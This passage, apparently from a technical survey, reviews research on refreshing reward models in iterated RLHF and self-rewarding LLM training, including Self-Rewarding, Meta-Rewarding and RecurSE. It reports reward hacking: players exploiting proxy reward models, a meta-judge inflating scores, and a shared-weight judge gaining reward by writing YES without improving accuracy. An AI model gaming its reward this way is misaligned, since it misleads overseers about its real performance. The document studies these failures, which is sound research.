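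Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure partly to a loss of variety. Long training concentrates the player's probability on a few kinds of answer, so the player seldom writes the alternatives that a better referee could reward. The player also drifts further from the original model over successive rounds, because each round measures the KL penalty from a new starting point. SPPO has the same weakness, which RSPO remedies by penalizing distance from the original model.

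Most self-play loops, including SPPO, continue from the latest player. This experiment suggests that a better referee may not undo damage from earlier rounds, but it does not show that continuing always fails. The players were small, the penalty was almost zero and each round went far past the point of overoptimisation. A loop that stops each round earlier has less damage to undo. Resetting makes the player relearn everything useful from earlier rounds and limits its progress to what one round of training can achieve.

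#### What the average score misses

Two reward models can score the average answer similarly but differ on the highest-scoring ones, which influence training most. Wolf and colleagues therefore compared the whole distributions of proxy and gold scores. They first rescaled each set of scores to have a mean of zero and a variance of one, so that a change of scale between rounds would not count as a difference. They then calculated the maximum mean discrepancy, which measures how much two distributions differ.

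The discrepancy fell at first as the player moved towards the kind of answer in the proxy's training data. It rose again in all four rounds, fastest in the first, once the player had moved well beyond those answers. A retrained proxy is most accurate on answers like those of the player that supplied its data, and training soon changes how the player answers.

Repeated retraining could in principle reach a point where this no longer matters. In the theory of *performative prediction*, which deals with models that change the data they are later tested on, a reward model would be stable if it stayed the same when researchers optimised a player against it and retrained the reward model on the results. One theorem guarantees rapid convergence to a stable model if, among other conditions, a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the player's answers. Wolf and colleagues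 point out that PPO generally breaks this condition, because a slightly different reward can lead to a very different player.

### How quickly a judge goes out of date

A referee can also become less accurate because the answers it grades have changed, even if no model is exploiting it. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect using answers from models that had never trained against the judges.

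The researchers divided nine language models into two groups by strength. The weaker models, released between June and October 2024, solved 17–26% of a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems on a single attempt. The stronger ones, released between September 2024 and March 2025, solved 42–50%. For each problem, the researchers used an answer key to pair a correct answer with an incorrect one from the same model. They then trained three judges with 8 to 24 billion parameters on answers from one group and tested them on both. No judge trained on answers from its own base model.

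The score is *consistent accuracy*, the share of pairs in which the judge picks the correct answer whichever one comes first. A judge that guessed at random would score 25%. These are the results, in per cent, for judges trained with DPO and tested on new problems:

| Judge | Answers tested | No training | Trained on weaker models | Weaker, then stronger | Trained on stronger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
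| Llama 3.1 8B | Weaker | 30.8 | 39.4 | 40.1 | 39.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Stronger | 27.8 | 33.9 | 37.2 | 40.9 |
| Ministral 8B | Weaker | 33.8 | 56.4 | 55.3 | 57.2 |
| Ministral 8B | Stronger | 29.1 | 54.9 | 54.8 | 59.2 |
| Mistral Small 24B | Weaker | 40.8 | 68.6 | 66.8 | 66.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | Stronger | 38.0 | 65.4 | 66.1 | 69.7 |

Singh and colleagues trained each judge on the weaker models' answers using three different methods. In all nine cases, the trained judge did worse on the stronger models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. They interpret this as a failure to generalise to newer models. But the untrained judges' scores also fell, by 3.5 points on average, compared with 3.6 for the trained judges. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from the stronger models' answers being harder to judge, perhaps because their mistakes are less obvious.

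Comparing outdated and retrained judges on the same test is a better way to measure the harm from using an outdated judge. Judges trained on the stronger models' answers beat the outdated ones on those answers in all nine comparisons, by 4.1 points on average. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the judge imitates correct verdicts and explanations written by GPT-4o, added only 0.3 to 2.0 points. DPO, which also uses GPT-4o's incorrect verdicts, added 4.0 to 7.6 points, alone or combined with supervised fine-tuning.

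Retrained judges scored slightly lower on the weaker models' answers, by 1.1 points on average, with results ranging from a loss of 3.3 to a gain of 2.1. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from 14 fields, they gained 1.3 to 4.4 points on stronger answers and lost almost nothing on weaker ones. A retrained judge can therefore usually replace its predecessor, even for grading older answers.

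Continuing to train an existing judge takes less compute than starting again, and Singh and colleagues tried this too. They gave the DPO judges trained on weaker models one further pass through the stronger models' answers. On the stronger answers, the updated judges were still 3.7 to 4.3 points behind judges retrained from scratch, so the scores don't support the paper's conclusion that the extra pass nearly removed the advantage of retraining. The near-zero differences that the paper cites for two of the judges are their gains over the outdated judge, so they show that the extra training barely helped. With a looser setting of DPO's β, the 24-billion-parameter judge ended up 3 points below where it had started. The comparison somewhat favours retraining, because the retrained judges made three passes through the new data.

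The judges were also more accurate on problems they had trained on, even when the answers were new, by up to 10.2 points for the 24-billion-parameter judge. The average gain from retraining on stronger answers was 6.2 points on these familiar problems, compared with 4.1 on new ones. Many self-play loops reuse a fixed set of prompts. A referee retrained on the player's latest answers to those prompts may therefore improve more than a test on new questions would suggest, but its advantage will shrink when the prompts change.

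We can't convert these figures directly into a number of self-play rounds. The stronger models solved about twice as many problems as the weaker ones, and a single round usually changes a player much less than that. But none of these models had learned to exploit the judge. A player that trains against its referee may make the referee unreliable much sooner than ordinary progress would.

### Choosing a schedule

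There is little evidence on how often to refresh the referee. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that in DQN, targets that change at every step can make learning unstable, while targets that never change prevent progress. Neither Wolf and colleagues nor Singh and colleagues compared different refresh intervals. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) updates the player twice for every update of the reward model, over two rounds. It trains the reward model partly on comparisons between successive versions of the player, to help it keep up with changes in the answers. Training on only these comparisons made the reward model slightly less accurate.

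The distance the player has moved is probably a better guide to when to refresh the referee than the number of steps or rounds. In the experiment by Wolf and colleagues, the first proxy was useful near the original player and harmful beyond about 200 nats. That figure applies only to their models and data, and a team without a gold model can't see when the true score starts to fall. But it can use people or an answer key to check a sample of the player's latest answers, and retrain the referee when its accuracy on them starts to drop.

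The case for keeping old preference data is stronger, especially if the player is reset to its starting weights. A reset player begins by writing the same kinds of answer as in the first round, so the referee still has to grade those well. If the player continues from its latest weights, old answers become less relevant, although the extra comparisons may still make the referee more accurate.

Researchers can also train a new referee between rounds instead of updating the old one. Wolf and colleagues trained every proxy from the same base model, and in the study by Singh and colleagues, judges retrained from scratch did better than judges updated from older ones. The new referee can still learn from all the old data.

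Resetting the player has a precedent in early work on AI assistants. According to Wolf and colleagues, Yuntao Bai and colleagues introduced iterated RLHF in 2022 because their reward model had seen too few high-scoring answers to judge them reliably. In each round, they collected new preferences and restarted the player from the supervised model. *Qwen-CUA* (2026), which describes an agent that operates computers, uses a similar reset. Between training runs, the developers collect new demonstrations for tasks the agent still fails, choose new reinforcement-learning tasks, and restart supervised training from the same earlier checkpoint rather than from the latest agent. Because the data, teachers and tasks all change together, the developers warn against treating the agent's progress as a controlled result. The report therefore shows that resetting is practical in a large current system,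 but not how much it contributes to the agent's progress.

The referee needs reliable labels under any refresh schedule. Wolf and colleagues used a gold model whose labels were correct by definition, and Singh and colleagues used an answer key. Human labels contain errors, and in at least one experiment a player kept exploiting its reward model after retraining. A self-judge normally gets no outside labels, so some methods use the previous checkpoint to check its rankings.

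## A model that scores its own answers (Self-Rewarding Language Models)

When a model judges its own answers, each round of training also updates the referee. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) saw this as an advantage in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They argued that a frozen reward model limits the player to the quality of the human preferences it was trained on, whereas a model that grades its own answers might grade better as it learns to write better. Most later work on self-judges builds on their experiment.

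### One model in both roles

Yuan and colleagues started from Llama 2 70B, a pretrained model without instruction tuning. They fine-tuned it on two sets of examples from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations that people wrote and ranked. One set held 3,200 instructions with highly ranked human answers. The other held 1,630 examples of judging, each with an instruction, an answer, a short justification and a score out of five.

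Open Assistant contains human rankings of answers but no scores or justifications, so the researchers fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 on the instruction examples alone and prompted it to write them. They kept the judgements whose scores put the answers in the same order as the human ranking. The model gave a 4 more often than any other score, so they also discarded some of the judgements with that score. They then trained the self-judge on the remaining judgements.

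The judging prompt tells the model to add one point each if an answer is relevant, covers a substantial part of the question, is useful, is clear and well organised, and shows expert knowledge. With this prompt, the copy trained only on instructions agreed with the human ranking on 65.1% of pairs, compared with 26.6% with an older prompt that described the five grades as separate categories.

A fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, wrote the new instructions for self-training. The player wrote four answers to each instruction and scored each answer three times. The training program averaged the three scores, paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest, and dropped the pair if their averages were equal. It then trained the player on the remaining pairs with DPO.

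The paper calls the supervised model M1. M1's scores for its own answers produced 3,964 preference pairs for training M2, and M2's scores produced 6,942 pairs for training M3. The paper's "three iterations" include the supervised stage, so the model learned from its own scores only twice. An outside model also had some influence, since the researchers used Claude 2 to compare checkpoints and decide when to stop training.

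The rejected answers were essential. When the researchers instead added 11,254 perfect-scoring answers to the supervised training data, the resulting model won 29% of its comparisons with the baseline and lost 30%.

### Writing improved more than judging

Yuan and colleagues tested both skills at each stage. The judging figures below measure agreement with human rankings they kept out of training. All figures are percentages except the rank correlation.

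| | Instruction data only | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 win rate (raw) | – | 9.94 | 15.38 | 20.44 |
| Pairs in the same order as the human ranking | 65.1 | 78.7 | 80.4 | 81.7 |
| Answers scored 5 that people ranked highest | 39.6 | 41.5 | 44.3 | 43.2 |
| Whole ranking reproduced | 10.1 | 13.1 | 14.3 | 14.3 |
| Rank correlation (Spearman) | 0.253 | 0.279 | 0.331 | 0.349 |

The win rate doubled in two rounds of self-training. In direct comparisons judged by GPT-4, M2 beat M1 55.5% of the time and lost 11.7%, and M3 beat M2 47.7% of the time and lost 12.5%. The rest were ties. The researchers also judged answers to 50 instructions blind and found the same trend. Some of the gain may come from longer answers, since the average length more than doubled and these win rates are not adjusted for it.

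The gains did not extend to every skill. The win rate on AlpacaEval's mathematics and logic questions did not improve, and the GSM8K score fell from 60.27 for M1 to 57.70 for M3. Accuracy on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, fell from 35.48 to 31.86. Yuan and colleagues concluded that self-training mainly improves how the model uses its existing knowledge.

Judging improved much less. Training on the judging examples had already raised agreement on pairs by 13.6 points, about four fifths of the total gain, and the two rounds added 3 more. With only 541 evaluation examples, chance could account for a change of a point or two. The share of perfect scores that went to the best answer fell in the last round. This measure is especially important because the chosen answers come from the top of the scale.

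Self-training looks better on rank correlation, which rose by only 0.026 with the judging examples and by a further 0.070 with self-training. Tied scores are one possible reason the two measures differ. Without the judging examples, the model gave most answers a 4, and an agreement rate as low as 26.6% for the older prompt suggests that the pairwise measure counts ties as errors. If so, some of the 13.6-point gain in pairwise agreement may come from the model spreading out its scores rather than judging better.

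Judging improved even though self-training added no new judging examples. Yuan and colleagues suggest this happened because the model became better at following instructions in general, and a judging prompt is an instruction.

### What the missing comparison would show

The experiment has no run with M1 as a frozen judge throughout, so it cannot show whether updating the judge helped the player. M2 would have been the same in such a run, because M1 judged the answers used to train it. Only M3 could have benefited from an updated judge, because M2 judged its training answers and no model was trained on M3's judgments. M2's agreement with people was just 1.7 points higher than M1's.

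M3 also had the advantage of learning from 75% more pairs than M2, with answers from a better player. To isolate the judge's effect, the researchers could have had M1 score M2's answers, trained a second version of M3 on those scores, and compared the two versions.

An appendix describes a related test that ran the same loop without the 1,630 judging examples. The judge often failed to give a score in the required format, and the scores it did give were usually 4. The loop yielded only 541 pairs in its first round of self-training and 429 in its second. The players still improved on the baseline but fell far behind M2 and M3. The loop evidently can't work well unless the self-judge can tell answers apart. But the judge changed between rounds in this test too. The first round also had only about a seventh as many pairs as in the main experiment, so the players' weaker results may have more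 to do with the quantity of data than its accuracy.

Yuan and colleagues called their results preliminary because they had tried only one model in one setting. They expected the improvement to level off eventually.

### Whether judging keeps pace

Later experiments with more rounds give little support to the idea that judging improves by itself. In *Meta-Rewarding*, Wu and colleagues ran self-rewarding for four rounds as a baseline, with an added control on answer length. The judge's agreement with human rankings was 63.04%, 64.14%, 60.23% and 61.48%, ending slightly below where it began. The rank correlation also rose in round two and then fell below its first-round value. Meanwhile, the player's score on a conversation test rose a little, from 7.91 to 8.03 out of ten. These results are one reason to train the judge explicitly, as the main method in *Meta-Rewarding* does.

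A self-judge also can't be larger than its player. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), which studies self-rewarded moral argument, compared untrained Gemma 4 judges with 4 and 31 billion parameters on the quality of written arguments. Each judge saw every pair in both orders. The smaller judge failed to choose the same argument both times for 33.5% of pairs, compared with 10.7% for the larger. When the smaller judge was consistent, it agreed with people 78.5% of the time, about as often as the larger one. On this task, a small self-judge that discards its inconsistent verdicts loses a third of its comparisons but little accuracy.

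Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, gave a self-judge a narrower task and monitored it during training. Their players, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, are software agents that fix bugs in code repositories. Each player makes eight attempts at each bug, and automatic tests determine which pass. The reinforcement-learning method rewards an attempt for doing better than the others at the same bug, so if all eight fail, the player learns nothing from them.

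Behavioral Self-Rewarding (BSR) uses the current player to compare failed attempts in pairs. When judging, the player sees a correct fix that it doesn't see when attempting the bug. It decides which attempt made more progress and whether its preference is slight, clear or strong. A Bradley–Terry model turns these judgments into scores, which the training program converts into rewards between −0.15 and 0.15. A passing attempt gets a reward of 1, so a mistaken judgment can never rank a failed attempt above a successful one.

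On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, the 14-billion-parameter player trained with BSR for 400 steps solved 34.7%, compared with 32.1% when it learned from the tests alone. The 32-billion-parameter player solved 35.5% after 270 steps, compared with 34.4%, but this difference is within the variation between evaluation runs. Random rewards of the same size did not help the smaller player, so the judge's rankings must have contained useful information. Wu and colleagues also tried scoring each attempt separately against a list of criteria, which is closer to Yuan and colleagues' method, but preliminary runs showed no clear improvement.

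Every ten steps, the researchers had a separate model, Kimi K2.5, rejudge 200 of the player's comparisons. They measured agreement by macro F1, a score averaged over the two possible verdicts, on which random guessing gets about 0.5. Agreement was generally between 0.6 and 0.7 and fell somewhat late in training, while the player kept improving.

The slip may mean that the player became a worse judge, or that its failed attempts became harder to tell apart. Singh and colleagues found that even untrained judges did worse on answers from stronger models. Testing each checkpoint on the same set of comparisons would help separate the two explanations. In either case, BSR can tolerate some decline because the tests still determine which attempts succeed. This anchors the player's training, much as the game's own reward does in DQN.

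### When chosen and rejected answers become alike

Even an accurate self-judge may run out of useful pairs. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, traced this problem to DPO's gradient, the direction in which each pair changes the player's weights:

gradient = −β (1 − σ(r̂)) [ ∇ log π(chosen) − ∇ log π(rejected) ]

Here r̂ is the chosen answer's implicit reward minus the rejected answer's. The bracket contains two weight changes, one making the chosen answer more probable and the other making the rejected answer less probable. If the answers are nearly alike, the two changes almost cancel. Wang and colleagues prove that the size of the bracket is at most a constant times the distance between the model's internal representations of the two answers.

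They then ran self-rewarding for four rounds on Llama 3.1 8B and had GPT-4o-mini score the chosen and rejected answers. The average gap between the scores shrank to about a ninth, and the answers' representations became more similar. The researchers attribute this to the player's worst answers improving along with its best ones, while training reduces the variety of its answers. The shrinking gap could also mean that the self-judge was getting worse at picking the answer that GPT-4o-mini preferred. The growing similarity favours the researchers' explanation, but they did not measure the judge's accuracy directly.

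#### Old rejected answers and newer chosen ones

Their remedy takes the two answers in a pair from different versions of the player. Each round has these steps:

1. The current player and the original supervised model each write seven answers to every prompt, and the current player scores them all.
2. The current player's highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen one. The lowest-scoring answer from either model becomes the rejected one.
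3. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model, which writes seven more answers.
4. The current player scores the new answers. If the best of them beats the chosen answer, it takes its place.
5. The current player trains on the revised pairs, and the temporary model is no longer needed.

The current player is still the referee, so the method changes what the referee compares but not how it evolves. Each round trains two models, so Wang and colleagues compared two rounds of their method with four of ordinary self-rewarding. They also repeated both methods with AutoJ, an existing judge model that stayed frozen. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for Llama 3.1 8B, which started at 8.73%.

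| Judge | Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-judge | Ordinary | 13.29 | 17.00 | 17.54 | 19.92 |
| Self-judge | Temporal | 20.48 | 27.94 | – | – |
| AutoJ, 6B | Ordinary | 16.28 | 18.15 | 19.64 | 20.95 |
| AutoJ, 6B | Temporal | 22.67 | 22.30 | – | – |
| AutoJ, 13B | Ordinary | 14.59 | 19.42 | 21.43 | 19.59 |
| AutoJ, 13B | Temporal | 26.61 | 19.87 | – | – |

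With the self-judge, the temporal method finished 8 points ahead. Most of this lead came from the old rejected answers, since a version without the future model still reached 25.73% after four rounds, nearly 6 points above ordinary self-rewarding. The method also raised the best result for Qwen2.5-7B from 21.53% to 34.01%, but Llama 3.1 70B improved only from 35.57% to 38.70%. The conference version, *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* at ICML 2026, extends the idea to online reinforcement learning on mathematics.

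Under ordinary self-rewarding, both the 8-billion and the 70-billion-parameter Llama models had their highest length-controlled win rates in the fourth round, so the scores don't show the collapse of training that Wang and colleagues attribute to the loss of signal. Their theorem shows that learning would stop if the two answers became indistinguishable to the model, but it doesn't show that this happens within a few rounds.

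Other loops with prompted judges have declined sooner. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024), a baseline with a language-model judge got worse in its third round for both players tested. The paper suggests that using the same prompts in every round may have caused the decline.

#### A frozen outside judge

The AutoJ results come closer than Yuan and colleagues' experiment to a comparison of frozen and changing judges. Under the ordinary method, the player trained with the frozen 6-billion-parameter judge was about as good as the one trained with the self-judge. Wang and colleagues report a significant improvement with the larger AutoJ, but this depends on measures that don't control for answer length. After four rounds, the player trained with the larger AutoJ had a raw win rate of 28.94%, compared with 19.69% for the self-judge's player, but their length-controlled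 rates were 19.59% and 19.92%. Training with the larger AutoJ apparently led to longer answers.

Under the temporal method, the player that judged itself improved sharply in round two, while the player judged by the larger AutoJ lost almost 7 points. On Arena-Hard, however, AutoJ's player did better, scoring 22.4 against 14.6. AutoJ also differs from the self-judge in size and training, so a clear win for either would not show whether a judge should change. The frozen judge would have to be a copy of the original supervised model to test that.

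### A theory of self-rewarding

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, set out to prove that repeated self-rewarding can succeed even from a poor starting model. They replaced the prompted verdict with a simpler reward, the log-probability that the current model gives an answer:

r_t(y|x) = log π_t(y|x)

Under this definition, an answer gets a high reward because the model was already likely to write it, and no one asks the model to judge the answer.

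In an idealised case with the KL penalty weighted at 1, the best update squares every answer's probability and rescales the results to add up to one. If a model gives three answers with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, one round changes these to 65.8%, 23.7% and 10.5%, and a second round to 86.6%, 11.2% and 2.2%. The most likely answer becomes more likely whether or not it is correct, as wrong majority answers did in TTRL.

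The main theorem concerns this growing confidence. Let n be the number of pairs per round and T the number of rounds. With high probability over the training data, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the share of prompts for which the final model gives its own top answer a probability of 1 − δ or less is at most

(1 / (γ δ √n)) · [ 1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2) ]

The symbol γ stands for the smallest gap in log-probability between a top answer and the runner-up, and c stands for the lowest probability that any model in the sequence gives to its top answer. The quantity κ₀ measures the starting model's lack of confidence. It is the average, over prompts, of one divided by the probability that the starting model gives to its top answer.

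Fu and colleagues emphasise that the term with κ₀ shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, so a poor starting model matters less over time. They also prove that a single round can fail when κ₀ is large relative to n. But c covers the starting model too, so κ₀ cannot exceed 1/c, and the shrinking term is never larger than the constant one. No number of rounds can therefore reduce the bound by more than half.

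The bound is also very loose for long answers. If a model gives each token of a 200-token answer a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. With c at that value and 10,000 pairs per round, the constant term divided by √n is about 376. Dividing that by γδ would leave the bound far above 1 for any realistic gap, even though a share of prompts cannot exceed 1.

Fu and colleagues say Yuan and colleagues' results are consistent with their own theory, since performance improved over a few rounds. But a prompted judge can give a high score to an answer the model rarely writes, which a log-probability reward cannot do. The theorem therefore does not explain why Yuan and colleagues' judge improved, or show whether its scores would stay accurate with more training.

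The theory helps explain why useful pairs become scarce. In the three-answer example, the chance that two sampled answers differ falls from 62% to 50% after one round and to 24% after two. Fu and colleagues count the model's growing confidence as success, but it would leave a loop like Yuan and colleagues' with fewer distinct answers to compare.

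## Training the model's judging as well (Meta-Rewarding)

Self-rewarding trains the model only on its answers, so any improvement in its judging is a by-product. In *Meta-Rewarding*, Wu and colleagues argue that unless the judge improves too, the player will soon stop improving or start to exploit the judge's errors. They gave one model three roles. The *actor*, their word for the player, writes answers. The *judge* scores each answer out of five and explains the score. The *meta-judge* compares two of the judge's evaluations of the same answer and picks the more accurate one.

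Each round can then produce two kinds of DPO pair. The judge's scores determine the chosen and rejected answers, and the meta-judge's choices determine the chosen and rejected judgements. The model trains on both kinds together.

### From judgements to training pairs

Wu and colleagues started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and fine-tuned it on the judging examples from Yuan and colleagues' experiment. In each of four rounds, the model wrote seven answers to each of 5,000 prompts and judged every answer 11 times. They settled on 11 because more judgements did not bring the average score closer to human opinion in early tests. They took the chosen and rejected answers from the top and bottom of the range of average scores, favouring shorter answers when scores were close.

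To make a pair of judgements, the training program takes these steps for each prompt:

1. It selects the answer whose 11 scores vary most, because the judge is least certain about that one.
2. The meta-judge compares every judgement of that answer with every other, in both orders. Eleven judgements make 55 pairs, so this takes up to 110 comparisons.
3. The program weights each win by the winner's position in the prompt.
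4. It fits an Elo score, a rating of the kind used in chess, to each judgement. The highest-rated judgement becomes the chosen one and the lowest-rated the rejected one.
5. It drops the pair if the chosen judgement is too long, because the meta-judge tends to prefer long judgements.

The weights in step 3 are meant to offset a preference for whichever judgement comes first or second:

weight of a win in first place = wins in second place / all wins

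weight of a win in second place = wins in first place / all wins

If the judgement shown first wins 60% of all comparisons, a win in first place earns 0.4 points and a win in second place earns 0.6. A judgement that beats another in both orders gets 1 point. If the meta-judge picks whichever comes first both times, each judgement gets 0.4 points, which is a draw. Running both orders is therefore enough to stop position from favouring either judgement, and the weights reduce the influence of these draws on the ratings.

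With B(m,n) for the points that judgement m won against judgement n, the Elo scores ε are those that maximise

Σ B(m,n) log σ( ε(m) − ε(n) )

This is the Bradley–Terry model again, fitted to judgements instead of answers.

The model trained on pairs of judgements only in the first two rounds. In rounds three and four, it trained on answers alone, though its judging could still change because all three roles share the same weights.

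### Results over four rounds

Wu and colleagues compared Meta-Rewarding with self-rewarding from the same starting point. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and scores on Arena-Hard, in per cent.

| | AlpacaEval 2, self-rewarding | AlpacaEval 2, Meta-Rewarding | Arena-Hard, self-rewarding | Arena-Hard, Meta-Rewarding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.92 | 22.92 | 20.6 | 20.6 |
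| After the judging examples | 25.47 | 25.47 | 24.2 | 24.2 |
| Round 1 | 26.93 | 27.85 | 23.2 | 25.1 |
| Round 2 | 30.38 | 32.66 | 26.3 | 27.4 |
| Round 3 | 34.87 | 35.45 | 28.2 | 27.6 |
| Round 4 | 35.49 | 39.44 | 27.3 | 29.1 |

Meta-Rewarding improved the AlpacaEval 2 win rate in every round and finished about 4 points ahead of self-rewarding. The two methods were only 0.6 points apart after round three, so nearly all of that lead appeared in round four. On Arena-Hard, self-rewarding was slightly ahead after round three, and the final difference of 1.8 points is within each score's margin of error of about 2 points. The judging examples, which come from human rankings, account for 3.6 points of the 8.5-point rise on Arena-Hard.

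The win rate rose in 17 of AlpacaEval's 18 question categories, but only slightly in mathematics and travel. On MT-Bench, the score for the first turn rose from 8.32 to 8.74 out of ten, while the score for the second turn fell from 7.91 to 7.84. All the training prompts were single-turn.

The researchers also tried a frozen outside referee, the 34-billion-parameter reward model Starling-RM-34B, to choose the answer pairs in round one. The player's win rate fell from 25.47% to 24.63%, whereas Meta-Rewarding raised it to 27.85%. The researchers suggest that Starling may favour long answers. The result probably reflects a weakness of this reward model rather than of frozen referees in general, because the same Llama model reached 31.73% after one round with SPPO's far smaller frozen referee.

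### How the meta-judge drifted

After one round of training, the share of cases in which the meta-judge preferred the judgement that gave the higher score rose from 63.0% in round one to 97.7% in round two. At 97.7%, it can rarely choose the lower score, even when the lower score is right.

Suppose the judge gives an answer two 3s, six 4s and three 5s. A meta-judge that nearly always prefers the higher score will rate one of the 5s highest and one of the 3s lowest. DPO then makes the judge more likely to give similar answers a 5, whether or not they deserve it. After two rounds, the judge's mean score had risen from 4.1 to more than 4.7. The researchers measured this rise on answers from the starting model, so it came entirely from the judge.

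Higher scores need not change which answer the judge ranks first, but the scale stops at five, so the judge became less able to tell answers apart as scores approached that maximum. It also began to give scores such as 4.5, 4.75 and 4.9, although the scoring instructions use only whole points. Wu and colleagues note that these fractions helped it separate answers near the top.

The meta-judge's position bias also grew. The first-placed judgement won 43.9% of comparisons in round one and 68.1% in round two. When both judgements gave the same score, the first-placed one's share rose from 47.8% to 87.8%. If the meta-judge saw all these same-score pairs in both orders and always chose a winner, it must have reversed its choice with the order in at least three quarters of them in round two.

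Wu and colleagues say that this position bias hindered further improvement in round three and the inflated scores sped up saturation. The player kept improving after training on judgements stopped, and rounds three and four produced almost half of its total gain after the initial fine-tuning.

### Whether better judging explains the better player

The researchers attribute Meta-Rewarding's lead to training the judge. They tested the judges in three ways. In one test, each judge scored seven answers from the starting model, and GPT-4 compared the judge's highest- and lowest-scoring answers. In another, all judges ranked the same 170 pairs, which GPT-4 had already labelled. The third measured agreement with human rankings. The table shows percentage agreement, with self-rewarding before the slash and Meta-Rewarding after it.

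| | GPT-4, judge's own pairs | GPT-4, same pairs for all | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before round 1 | 61.66 | 51.48 | 63.20 |
| Round 1 | 55.17 / 60.06 | 56.54 / 56.54 | 63.04 / 57.73 |
| Round 2 | 54.89 / 61.57 | 52.67 / 55.05 | 64.14 / 66.64 |
| Round 3 | 61.13 / 63.43 | 55.65 / 58.63 | 60.23 / 63.35 |
| Round 4 | 64.44 / 64.50 | 52.97 / 57.44 | 61.48 / 62.96 |

On the first test, the two judges were almost equally accurate by round four, at 64.50% with judge training and 64.44% without it. Self-rewarding's judge had lost accuracy in round one, then recovered without training on any pairs of judgements. Judge training avoided most of this early dip but was not needed to reach the final accuracy on this test. On the shared pairs, the trained judge was still 4.5 points ahead, a difference of only about eight pairs out of 170.

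The judge's agreement with people peaked in round two, when its scores were already inflated, and by round four had fallen to no better than before round one. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model's answers had become unlike the human-written answers in the test, and they acknowledge that the judge improved little on answers it had not written. The survey *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026) says that Meta-Rewarding agrees with both GPT-4 and people significantly better than self-rewarding does. This was true in some rounds, but the final figures support the claim much less.

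The judges' tie in round four doesn't refute the researchers' explanation, because no player learned from the round-four judges. The round-four players learned from the round-three judges' scores, and in round three the trained judge was ahead by 2 to 3 points on all three tests. That lead fits the large gain Meta-Rewarding made in round four.

The earlier rounds fit less well, because a larger lead in judging did not reliably produce a larger gain for the player. The trained judge's lead on its own pairs was widest after round two, at 6.7 points, and it was also ahead on the other tests. Yet the player that learned from that judge's scores in round three gained only 2.8 points, while the self-rewarding player gained 4.5. In round two, the Meta-Rewarding player gained more than the self-rewarding player even though its judge agreed with people 5.3 points less often.

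Other differences between the runs may have contributed to the gap. Wu and colleagues used the same length-control rule for both methods but set it to different strengths, and they selected checkpoints from different points in training. A stronger length-control setting in round four raised the self-rewarding player to only 35.83%, so the setting in that round does not explain the gap. Training on judgements might also directly improve the model's answers, since both tasks use the same weights. To separate these effects, researchers could have the trained judge score the self-rewarding player's answers without adding pairs of judgements to the player's training.

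There is some independent evidence that Meta-Rewarding does better than self-rewarding. In *SERL*, Ou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) ran both methods on Qwen3-8B without the initial fine-tuning on judging examples. The untrained model had a length-controlled win rate of 52.37%. Self-rewarding lowered it to 51.29%, while Meta-Rewarding raised it to 54.73%. The 3.4-point difference between the methods is close to the difference on Llama. Both methods were baselines, so the researchers had little reason to favour one over the other.

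SERL, their own method, trains the judge without a meta-judge. The model compares its answers in pairs several times, and each answer's reward depends on how often it wins. A verdict gets +1 if it agrees with the resulting overall ranking and −1 if it disagrees. SERL reached 59.90%, but it also uses online reinforcement learning and pairwise comparisons, so training the judge may explain only part of the gain. The reward for verdicts favours agreement with the majority, so it can't correct an error that most verdicts share.

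### A judge trained with its own checker (RecurSE)

In *RecurSE*, Liu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) directly compared a changing referee with a frozen copy of the starting model, which the self-rewarding and Meta-Rewarding experiments did not do. The player, the model being trained, is itself a judge. It reads another model's response and decides whether the response meets each of several fixed criteria, giving its reasoning and a YES or NO for each.

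The referee is a *checker*, a copy of the same model that receives the judge's latest weights after every training step. It reads the judge's reasoning and verdicts and gives them one overall score from 0 to 4. The judge writes eight judgements for each response, and reinforcement learning favours those that score above the group's average. No human label or outside model contributes to this reward.

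#### A shortcut through the word YES

In an earlier design, the checker, like the judge, answered YES or NO. It was asked whether the judge had assessed each criterion correctly, and the reward was the share of its answers that were YES. Because the two roles shared weights, training that made the judge more likely to write YES had the same effect on the checker. Between steps 10 and 100, the judge's share of YES verdicts rose from 73.0% to 79.1% and the reward rose from 0.465 to 0.698, but the judge's accuracy stayed at 73%.

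With scores from 0 to 4, the share of YES verdicts stayed near 70%, and accuracy rose from 72.4% to 78.7%. The problem resembles the inflation in Meta-Rewarding, where the same model gives the scores and decides which scores are best. In both cases, a habit learned in one role can increase the reward given in the other. Liu and colleagues say their change removes the most direct shortcut but may leave others.

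#### Synchronised and frozen checkers

The main comparison used Qwen3.5-9B as the judge for 200 steps. In the table, the first figure is from the best checkpoint and the second is from the end of training. The hard criteria come from a validation set of 100 prompts with labels that people verified. HealthBench measures agreement with doctors on medical answers, and RubricBench measures how often the judge picks the better of two responses, both in per cent. CheckEval measures correlation with human ratings of summaries.

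| Checker | Hard criteria (%) | RubricBench | HealthBench | CheckEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained judge) | 60.8 | 76.0 | 82.5 | 0.422 |
| Synchronised, 9B | 73.7 / 75.9 | 79.1 / 77.8 | 85.9 / 82.9 | 0.441 / 0.345 |
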